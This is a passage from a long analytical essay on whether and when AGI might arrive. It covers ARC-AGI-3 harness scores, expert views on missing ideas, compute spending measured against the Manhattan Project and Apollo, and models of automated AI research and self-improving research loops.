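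- The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. Astra scored 62.7% this way, at a cost of about $26,000.
- The provider adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long conversations. Astra scored 99.9% this way, for about $19,000.

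Astra's lower score, 62.7%, is the right one to compare with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because both came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% instead. The improvement from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large.

The higher score shows what the whole system can do. With its reasoning setting turned off, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, far more than it scored at maximum reasoning in the standard harness. OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that poor handling of memory was holding its models back. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but ARC Prize's own runs support it for Astra. TNW also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing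 every level with a harness built by Nvidia. So part of what had looked like an inability to reason was a failure to keep track of information, and engineers could fix much of it without a new theory of intelligence.

Astra also learned efficiently. On 96% of levels, it used fewer moves in the adapter than the median person who finished the level. ARC Prize admits it had expected people to keep their advantage in efficiency. It still does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world problems.

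Others reached different verdicts on the same model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced on 6 September that AGI had arrived, without defining it, and Marcus objected within hours. Forrester, a consultancy that sells advice on the subject, agreed with Huang in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, using its own definition. It also complained that Marcus, who had helped write the 2025 definition, now argued from a more demanding list of ten requirements.

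Forrester concedes that Astra loses whatever it learns when the session ends. This is the long-term memory problem that Hendrycks and colleagues identified, and a better harness does not remove it. Astra's success in the adapter is a good example of what they call a contortion, since the system compensates for missing long-term memory by managing its short-term memory well. This workaround may take AI much further than they expected, but a game that lasts a few hours is a poor test of whether it could replace months of experience in a job.

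Models have improved faster on long tasks. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, gave Pokémon as an example of a multi-day task that frontier models could not complete. By July 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take humans. In May 2026, it put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

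The table compares four abilities that critics had called missing with the evidence from 2026.

| Ability | Evidence that it was missing | Evidence from 2026 | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about new problems | 43% on the first ARC test in July 2024 | 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness | Problems without fixed rules or clear goals |
| Long tasks | Failure at a children's game that takes days | A finished Pokémon game; software tasks of 16 hours or more | Work that takes weeks and is hard to check |
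| Continual learning | 0% for GPT-5 on storing memories | Fast learning within one session | Keeping what it has learned afterwards |
| Reliability | Frequent invented facts in 2024 | Astra's hallucination rate on one independent test was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor | Whether it can fall low enough for unsupervised work |

Two of the four gaps have therefore narrowed a great deal, and two remain serious. At least some of the items on the 2024 list turned out not to be missing discoveries.

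The history of the ARC tests also suggests that the lists have been incomplete. ARC Prize designed each new version around weaknesses that remained after progress on the previous one. The second version added puzzles with more dependent steps, and the third added exploration, memory and the need to discover the goal. After Astra's result, ARC Prize began to consider tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. It seems that nobody knew the full list in 2019, and that researchers could see the next gap only after closing the previous one. Critics can call the new versions moving the goalposts, but that seems less likely. A real roadmap would show most of the gaps at the start.

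### Missing abilities or missing ideas?

Experts who agree that an ability is missing can still disagree about whether it needs a new idea. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Nineteen months earlier, Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, had argued in the essay he co-wrote that no one knew how, though he made clear that it did not represent the company's views. In between, OpenAI had introduced models that learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning. The best argument for Altman's position is that systems companies later developed from the same broad methods could solve novel puzzles and complete long tasks. Outsiders cannot rule out that OpenAI also found something new, since it does not publish how it builds its models. Altman also had investors to persuade,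 and he did not list the remaining steps so that others could check them.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took a middle position in December 2025. He said companies should push scaling as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it. But he suspected one or two more breakthroughs would be needed, and he has named continual learning and better long-term planning among the gaps. His view fits the 2026 evidence well, since models improved greatly while memory storage remained a problem. It is also hard to refute, because any surprise could count as one of the breakthroughs.

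Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thought the field was now returning to research, with much bigger computers, mainly because models generalise far worse than people. A model may do brilliantly in programming contests and then make elementary mistakes in ordinary programming. He added that companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to spend money. On his account, something rather like a runway existed for about five years, but it produced better language models, not AGI. Astra's results on unfamiliar games count against the strongest form of his claim about generalisation, though they do not show that Astra generalises as well as people do outside games.

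Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, does not think language models are a viable path to human-level intelligence, a view he still held in September 2026, according to the French magazine *Alliancy*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports his argument that models that predict the next word lack an internal model of the world, grounding in the senses and the capacity to plan. He proposes systems that learn abstract representations by observing the world, without having to predict every detail. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote itself compact models of each game and planned with them, which is some evidence against his argument. He could reply that a game with a few logical rules is much easier to model than a kitchen. LeCun and Sutskever both run companies that depend on new ideas being necessary, so neither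 is more disinterested than Altman.

A wider group of researchers was sceptical about scaling in 2025. That March, a panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, included a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. Some 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The respondents were not a random sample, and they answered well before the results of 2026. The larger expert survey that Sarma and colleagues cite appeared in October 2025, but its answers date from 2023 and are mainly about when AI will reach certain levels.

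The AAAI question also combined very different opinions. Hassabis and LeCun could both have answered "unlikely", although Hassabis expects a couple of additions to current methods and LeCun expects a replacement. It is also unclear whether "current AI approaches" includes reinforcement learning or a better harness. The 76% is therefore good evidence that most respondents did not think greater size alone would produce AGI, but weak evidence that they thought deep learning was the wrong foundation.

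In a report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, Sarma and colleagues suggest settling the dispute by watching whether training runs that cost $10 billion or more produce models that can handle truly new tasks, causal reasoning and long problems, and not just familiar tests. Astra is some evidence that current methods are enough. Success outside games, on goals that nobody has specified neatly, would be much stronger evidence.

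Hassabis's differences with LeCun would matter more to a sprint than his differences with Altman. If continual learning is the main gap, a large project could fund several solutions at once, as the Manhattan Project did with methods of making bomb material. Hendrycks and colleagues mention one candidate, a small added module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it gains experience. The project might fail, but its researchers would know what to work on. If LeCun is right, most of a sprint's money would go into the wrong kind of system, much as Japan's did in the 1980s. It could help to survey researchers, have each name the missing ideas separately, and measure how far their lists overlap.

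## Who holds the resources, and how much could a state add?

A project that knew which ideas were missing would still need someone to pay for it. In 2020, Levin and Maas assumed that a sprint would cost more than private companies could raise. Since then, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have raised their combined capital spending from $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the companies' own forecasts for 2026, which came to at least $640 billion in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October.

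Berg and Ho (2025) estimate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an Epoch AI analysis, that the Manhattan Project's peak share of US GDP would be about $122 billion a year today. The four companies plan to spend about six times as much. SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, plans to spend even more relative to its size. It plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, mostly or entirely on its Colossus data centres, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Finance.ua in *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

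### How much of the money pays for AI research?

Much of this spending has little to do with AGI. Of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026, $51.1 billion went to its cloud business and the rest to its other operations. Even AI chips are mostly used for other work. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its compute to recommend posts and advertisements. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

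The developers also use much of their share to serve customers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. If the five developers use 40% of what it buys, and half of that is for research, their research accounts for about $200 billion a year, or 0.7% of US GDP. This estimate is crude, because companies use their chips for several years and the shares may have changed since 2025. It still suggests that the five together are spending on the scale of a sprint.

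But they are rivals, so they repeat some of each other's work, and each has far fewer resources than a sprint would. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026. If half of that pays for research, its research compute would cost about $25 billion, roughly a fifth of what the Manhattan Project would cost per year today.

The table compares these sums, using the GDP of $30.5 trillion that Berg and Ho's figures imply.

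| Spending in one year | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute, 2026 | $50 billion | 0.16% |
| Manhattan Project at its peak, scaled to today | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA at the peak of Apollo, scaled to today | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| SpaceX's capital plan for 2027 | $278 billion | 0.9% |
| Ten times OpenAI's compute | $500 billion | 1.6% |
| Capital plans of the four companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.4% |
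| A hundred times OpenAI's compute | $5 trillion | 16% |

Levin and Maas's range for a sprint starts at ten times OpenAI's compute budget, which would take four times the share of the economy that the Manhattan Project did. A frightened government could perhaps find that much, but the top of the range, a hundred times OpenAI's budget, would be out of reach in anything short of a total war. So a state that relied on money alone could spend at most about ten times as much as a leading company.

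### What a national project could buy

Berg and Ho imagine a project that the US government starts, that pools the private sector's AI resources, and that spends a share of GDP similar to the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Their main calculation uses the higher, Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year, which is twice Levin and Maas's yardstick because it counts all of NASA's spending. It runs as follows:

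- The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going on hardware.
- Each dollar initially buys 2.2 × 10^10 operations a second, which works out at about $45,000 for an Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. Chips give 30% more computing per dollar each year, so three years of spending buy 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 times as much as the first year alone.
- The chips train one model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of their rated speed.
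- They work with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed.

Multiplying these together gives

0.8 × 3.99 × (2.44 × 10^11) × (2.2 × 10^10) × (8.64 × 10^6) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

Berg and Ho describe 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP as about 10,000 times the compute that trained GPT-4, but it is about 5,700 times GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25. The larger ratio fits their headline figure of 2 × 10^29, which they think a project could reach by the end of 2027. With a Manhattan-sized budget of $122 billion a year, the same calculation gives about 6 × 10^28.

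Berg and Ho's second calculation starts from Nvidia's sales. If these had kept growing on trend, American buyers would have spent an average of about $230 billion a year on AI hardware, enough for the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. Berg and Ho estimate that a 100-day run on all of them would use 3 × 10^29 FLOP. At the H100's rated 8-bit speed and 40% utilisation, the total would be nearer 1.8 × 10^29, which is still close to the headline figure.

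The two calculations agree because American companies were already on course to spend an Apollo-sized sum. Much of a national project's advantage would therefore come from using everyone's chips on one model. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would multiply the compute of the largest project by four or five. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, so pooling is worth roughly one year of growth. Berg and Ho put the whole project about two years ahead of schedule. As a check, without a national project, fourfold annual growth from GPT-4's release in March 2023 would bring companies to 2 × 10^29 FLOP late in 2029.

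Berg and Ho measure compute, but more compute does not bring AGI proportionally closer. They also warn that some of the work has to happen in order. Developers scale up through a series of test runs. GPT-4.5 took OpenAI more time and human effort than expected, perhaps partly for this reason. A project that skipped from today's models to one several hundred times larger would take a considerable risk with its only large run.

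### Power and chips

Berg and Ho calculate that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), more than the 5.7 GW that New York City uses on average. Power stations of more than 3 GW have taken around five years to build. But companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first. Berg and Ho conclude that chips would run short before power did.

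Berg and Ho's power estimate looks too low. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 29 GW. Even if chips became 40% more efficient each year for two years, as Berg and Ho assume, the total would be about 15 GW, which is twice their estimate and well above the 8.8 GW of planned gas plants.

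Companies have since made much larger plans. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of gas capacity that developers plan to dedicate to data centres. Not all of it will be built, and getting permission can be harder than buying turbines. SpaceX has turbines for about 2.5 GW at Colossus 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*, but emissions rules will eventually let it run only about half of them. Mississippi is allowing the rest until July 2027. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* reports that opponents in Utah have delayed a data centre that would use more electricity than the rest of the state. A government could probably help a sprint more by overriding obstacles like these than by giving it more money.

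Chips are selling faster than Berg and Ho expected. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for a single quarter in late 2026, or $430 billion at an annual rate. This figure is worldwide, but American buyers would need to account for only 54% of it to exceed the projected $230 billion. A sudden government order would still push up prices. Hourly rents for AI chips have already risen about 30% in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. A war over Taiwan, where Nvidia's most advanced chips are made, might both give a government a reason to start a sprint and cut off its chip supply.

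### How far have companies closed the gap?

OpenAI may have nearly as much total compute as the imagined national project on the same date. It expects its data-centre capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, and efficiency improves by 40% a year, OpenAI would have about 22 million H100-equivalents, or 80% of the national project's 27 million. But it would spread them over many sites and would probably use about half to serve customers.

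No company is close to having that much compute in one place. Epoch AI finds that the compute at the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2, now the largest, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If the doubling continued, a single site would reach 27 million in mid-2029, a year and a half after Berg and Ho's date. Known plans are slower. The largest site on Epoch's list for 2030 is one that OpenAI will use in New Mexico. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that it will have 5.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. Companies can try to train one model across several sites, and the size of any single site would matter less if they succeeded.

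### Who controls the chips?

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The companies that build the leading models often rent their compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware, and Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, one of its rivals. The next table gives Epoch's estimates of how much compute each developer used, whether owned or rented.

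| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

A government that pooled these five would have had about 3.5 times OpenAI's compute. To get much more, it would have to take chips from the owners as well. The five largest owners had about 14 million H100-equivalents, eight times what OpenAI used. Taking all those chips would shut down a large part of the world's cloud computing and Google's and Meta's advertising systems. A government that nationalised only OpenAI would get its staff and models but hardly any chips.

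The largest sites are mostly American. The Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most power, at 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, with 824, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 has more computing capacity than New Carlisle but less power. The fifth-largest site by computing capacity is in Malaysia, where the US government would find it much harder to take control.

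Compute may soon become more concentrated. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their supply each year while the world's total triples. They would then use about 80% within five years. After that, they could keep up the pace only if worldwide capital spending more than doubled every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, by the time a state started a sprint around 2030, the companies' own growth might have slowed and very few spare chips might be left to pool.

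### Open models and closed methods

Controlling most of the chips has not brought equal control over AI capabilities. Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI describes the models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as "not too far behind in quality". If progress depended almost entirely on compute, developers with far fewer chips should be far behind. Either good methods make up for much of the difference, or imitating a leading model is much cheaper than building the first one. If imitation explains it, a sprint might give its sponsor only a short lead, unless the sponsor also kept rivals from using or studying the result.

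The leading companies have become much more secretive about methods. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. DeepMind did much the same for Chinchilla in 2022 and published the formula behind it. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI, which tracks how much compute goes into each model, now has limited data on closed frontier models released after early 2025. Researchers at these companies still publish. For example, Google DeepMind published scaling laws for video games in 2026, but these would not help a rival much in copying the company's best language model.

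This fits what Levin and Maas expected on a runway. But OpenAI withheld GPT-4's details a few months after ChatGPT became a commercial success, so it had an ordinary business reason to keep them from competitors. It has also disclosed its data-centre capacity for three years running, which no other leading developer has done. A company that wanted to attract investors and protect its products would behave in roughly this way, whether or not it thought AGI was near.

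### A runway, good business or a bubble?

The companies now behave in one respect as Levin and Maas said actors on a runway would. They have raised money on a scale that hardly anyone expected in 2020, and rising chip rental prices suggest that they are short of compute rather than uses for it.

Customer demand is a simpler explanation for the spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald's count of how often companies mention "superintelligence" when they report their results was zero for both Amazon and Google in October. Executives may avoid the word because it sounds reckless, but the reasons they give for spending are about selling computing.

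OpenAI's use of its compute is also more consistent with good business than with a runway. A company that believed it was on a runway would have a strong reason to move chips from customers to research. OpenAI gave research a smaller share of its compute in 2025 than in 2024, but its total supply grew so fast that research compute at least doubled, even if OpenAI had used every chip for research in 2024.

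Many investors suspect a bubble, in which companies spend far more than they will earn back. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than the cash their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. In a Bank of America survey of fund managers in November 2026, a record net 38% said companies were investing too much, according to Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades*. Some 52% expected at least one of the largest data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months, up from 30% in October, according to Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה*.

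Fund managers can be wrong about technology, and the customers were more confident. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July, and none planned to cut their AI budget. But many expected to wait years for a return, and people say similar things in a bubble. Spending could also stay high for some time after confidence disappears, because companies order far ahead. Alphabet alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

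A bubble would therefore explain the amount of spending about as well as a runway would, and ordinary demand explains the revenue better than either. A bubble and a runway could also exist together, since investors might lose money on chips that turned out to be enough for AGI. A crash might help a government, which could then buy or rent computing cheaply. If the cut that fund managers expect does come, and a company gives up capacity for paying customers to keep its research going, that choice would be much better evidence of a runway than any of the spending so far.

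## How would a runway change AI timelines?

Forecasting the date of AGI on a runway would also require forecasting how much somebody would decide to spend. A sprint would bring the expected date forward. In the earlier worked example, it could cut 15 years to about 3.4. A runway should also narrow the range of plausible dates, because researchers would no longer be waiting for ideas that might take five years or fifty. But AI companies cannot keep multiplying their money, chips and staff every year, so progress may slow sharply if AGI has not arrived by about 2030.

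An earlier expected date for AGI and a narrower range of plausible dates need not go together. A lucky discovery could bring AGI closer but leave everyone just as unsure how much work remained. A good roadmap might show that fifteen years of work were unavoidable, which would narrow the range but make many people's expected date later.

Levin and Maas mentioned self-improving AI only as something that might follow AGI. If AI systems can do much of the research before AGI, both the expected date and the range around it could change a great deal.

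### Research talent that money can buy

In the 2020 account, research talent was the input that money could not reliably buy. That changes if AI systems running on chips can do the research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and one who had worked at a leading company guessed that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries.

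Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million automated researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate divides the tokens OpenAI can generate in a day, about 10^13, by the 500,000 or so that AI models produced in one set of research tests. Those runs lasted up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. The estimate assumes AI systems that match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's, and no such systems exist yet.

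A large number of researchers cannot always make up for a lack of ability. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the usual economic model of research absurdly implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same objection applies to copies of a mediocre AI. Copies of one model will also tend to make the same mistakes, so running a million of them does not produce a million independent attempts at a problem.

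If good automated researchers arrive, a large budget would speed up the search for missing ideas as well as the engineering. Heavy government spending could then be useful even before anyone had a roadmap, although Levin and Maas thought spending that early would achieve little.

### When would the loop sustain itself?

Most technologies feed back into their own improvement to some extent, as AI that does AI research would, but their progress does not keep accelerating because the easy improvements run out. In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reduced the question of whether AI progress would keep accelerating to a single number, r. They started from the point at which AI does all AI research, with a fixed stock of chips. The number r is how many times software efficiency, meaning the amount of work AI systems can do with each chip, doubles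 when cumulative research effort doubles.

Doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. If r is above 1, each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though AI is doing all the research. In Jones's equation, r equals λ/β, where λ measures the benefit of adding researchers and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

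Small differences in r matter enormously. As an illustration, suppose that AI already does all AI research, AGI needs ten more doublings of software efficiency, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the recent rate. With λ set to 1, the ten doublings take this long:

| r | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 years |
| 1 | 3 years 9 months |
| 1.4 | 1 year 10 months |

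Two forecasters could agree on how much progress AGI still needed and how fast AI was improving, but still disagree by eighteen years about when AGI would arrive because they assumed different values of r. Automated research could therefore bring the expected date forward and widen the range of possible dates, whereas a runway should narrow that range.

Nobody has measured r well. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of three areas of AI research with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% ranges for two of the three extend below 1. Researchers collected the data while compute was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. But most estimates leave out improvements in later training and in the tools that models use, so the true value could be higher.

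The earlier calculation by Chan and colleagues, in which progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half, uses the averages of these estimates, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. This λ is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, whereas economists who study duplicated research usually find values well below 1. If λ were 0.7 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about two years and eight months.

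Progress can accelerate even if AI does only part of the research. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the research output from each unit of compute. The next table uses Tadepalli's formula to show total research output as a multiple of what the human staff would produce alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 10 times the human staff | AI labour worth 100 times the human staff | Unlimited AI labour |
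|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 134,000 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises output only about sixfold, because people still have to do the rest. Amdahl's law describes a similar bottleneck but would set the limit at twofold. The limit is higher here because, in this formula, extra work on some tasks can partly make up for less work on others. If AI can do 99% of the tasks but supplies only ten times as much labour as the human staff, output rises elevenfold, because the amount of AI labour limits it.

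Progress can accelerate without more chips or people only if capability and efficiency each have a return above 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. The result depended mostly on how fast efficiency improves. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth produced a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% mainly reflects uncertainty about it.

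### Would automated researchers run out of experiments?

Tadepalli counts the compute that runs automated researchers but not the compute they would need for experiments. Millions of them might spend most of their time waiting to use the same chips.

Economists describe this kind of bottleneck with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and research compute are equally important, and AI makes labour a thousand times more plentiful while compute stays fixed. Total research effort then rises about 266-fold if the elasticity is 2, but slightly less than doubles if it is 0.5.

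Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 27 annual observations between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee, which gave an elasticity of 2.58. On that estimate, researchers can largely make up for a shortage of compute.

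Whitfill and Wu then assumed that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest models. Those experiments had become more expensive relative to wages because the models had grown so much. Under this assumption, the same data gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments. If the elasticity is below 1, r no longer determines whether software progress could run away. It could do so only if it would also have run away with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

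The data are too poor to show which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because a fixed ratio keeps the number of possible full-size experiments constant.

The underlying question is how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Scaling laws let them predict a larger model's loss well, but its abilities less well. Even if researchers could always learn what they needed from experiments a thousandth the size of the largest model, those experiments would still need more compute as that model grew. To remove the bottleneck, researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments.

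### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the feedback in current AI research. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For progress to accelerate without more people or compute, three numbers multiplied together must exceed 1:

- The return to research is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. They put it at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year.
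- The gain from better algorithms is about 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency.
- The help that AI gives to research is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra ECI point. This is the number that nobody has measured properly.

The third number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would need to get about 15% more research done just by switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

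Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at 9% per point, based on reports from Anthropic's staff that Claude made them about four times as productive over a period when its models gained about 16 points. The fourfold estimate is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2% to 4% per point. But each additional point seems to help more than the last, so an average over the whole period may understate what the newest models contribute.

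The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the central figure in Epoch AI's more recent estimate, the threshold falls from 15% to about 9%. If they improve tenfold, it falls to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. Both calculations assume that research inputs still triple each year, but they may be growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

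A loop that cannot sustain itself could still change timelines. At 9% per point, the three numbers multiply to about 0.56. By the same model, algorithms would eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without feedback (1/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3). This speedup would require people and compute to keep growing, and progress would fade if they stopped.

The companies' own evidence is mixed. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from about 1% earlier in the year. Chan and colleagues describe this as work that AI completed on its own with only high-level human supervision. However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work and has not found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. The high share and the lack of a doubling are compatible, because if that 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before,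 research would be only about 35% faster.

OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI defined the term and measured the results itself, and people still set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours.

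AI systems seem better at carrying out research than at judging it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Two cases are weak evidence, and OpenAI has since released a stronger model. AI judgement is improving on narrower decisions. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic found in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for 2025 models.

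Field and colleagues also found more agreement about the next stage than about what might follow. In August and September 2025, 17 of their 25 interviewees described roughly the same path, from AI that helps with programming to AI that does research by itself. They disagreed about how long it would take and what would happen afterwards, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The sample probably exaggerates the agreement. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and chose some of them because they had already written about AI that improves itself.

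### What METR's time horizons can show

The most widely used measure of progress towards automated research is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. For models released since 2023, METR (2026) found the horizon doubled every 131 days on its new set of tasks, compared with 165 days on the old one. Changing the tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so part of the apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks.

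In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, already the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may not measure new models for some time, or at all. Somebody deciding whether to start a sprint now has the most use for the trend, but it has never been harder to measure.

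Extrapolating from 16 hours also gives very different answers depending on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Horizon in May 2028 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | About 170 hours, or one month of work |
| 4 months | About 1,000 hours, or six months of work |
| 3 months | About 4,100 hours, or two years of work |

The longest doubling time in the table is close to the average since 2019, and the shortest is close to the pace since 2024. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, expects the recent pace of about tenfold growth a year to slow in 2026 or 2027. By then, it argues, reinforcement learning will take up a sizeable fraction of compute spending. The post still gives a median estimate of three years to AGI.

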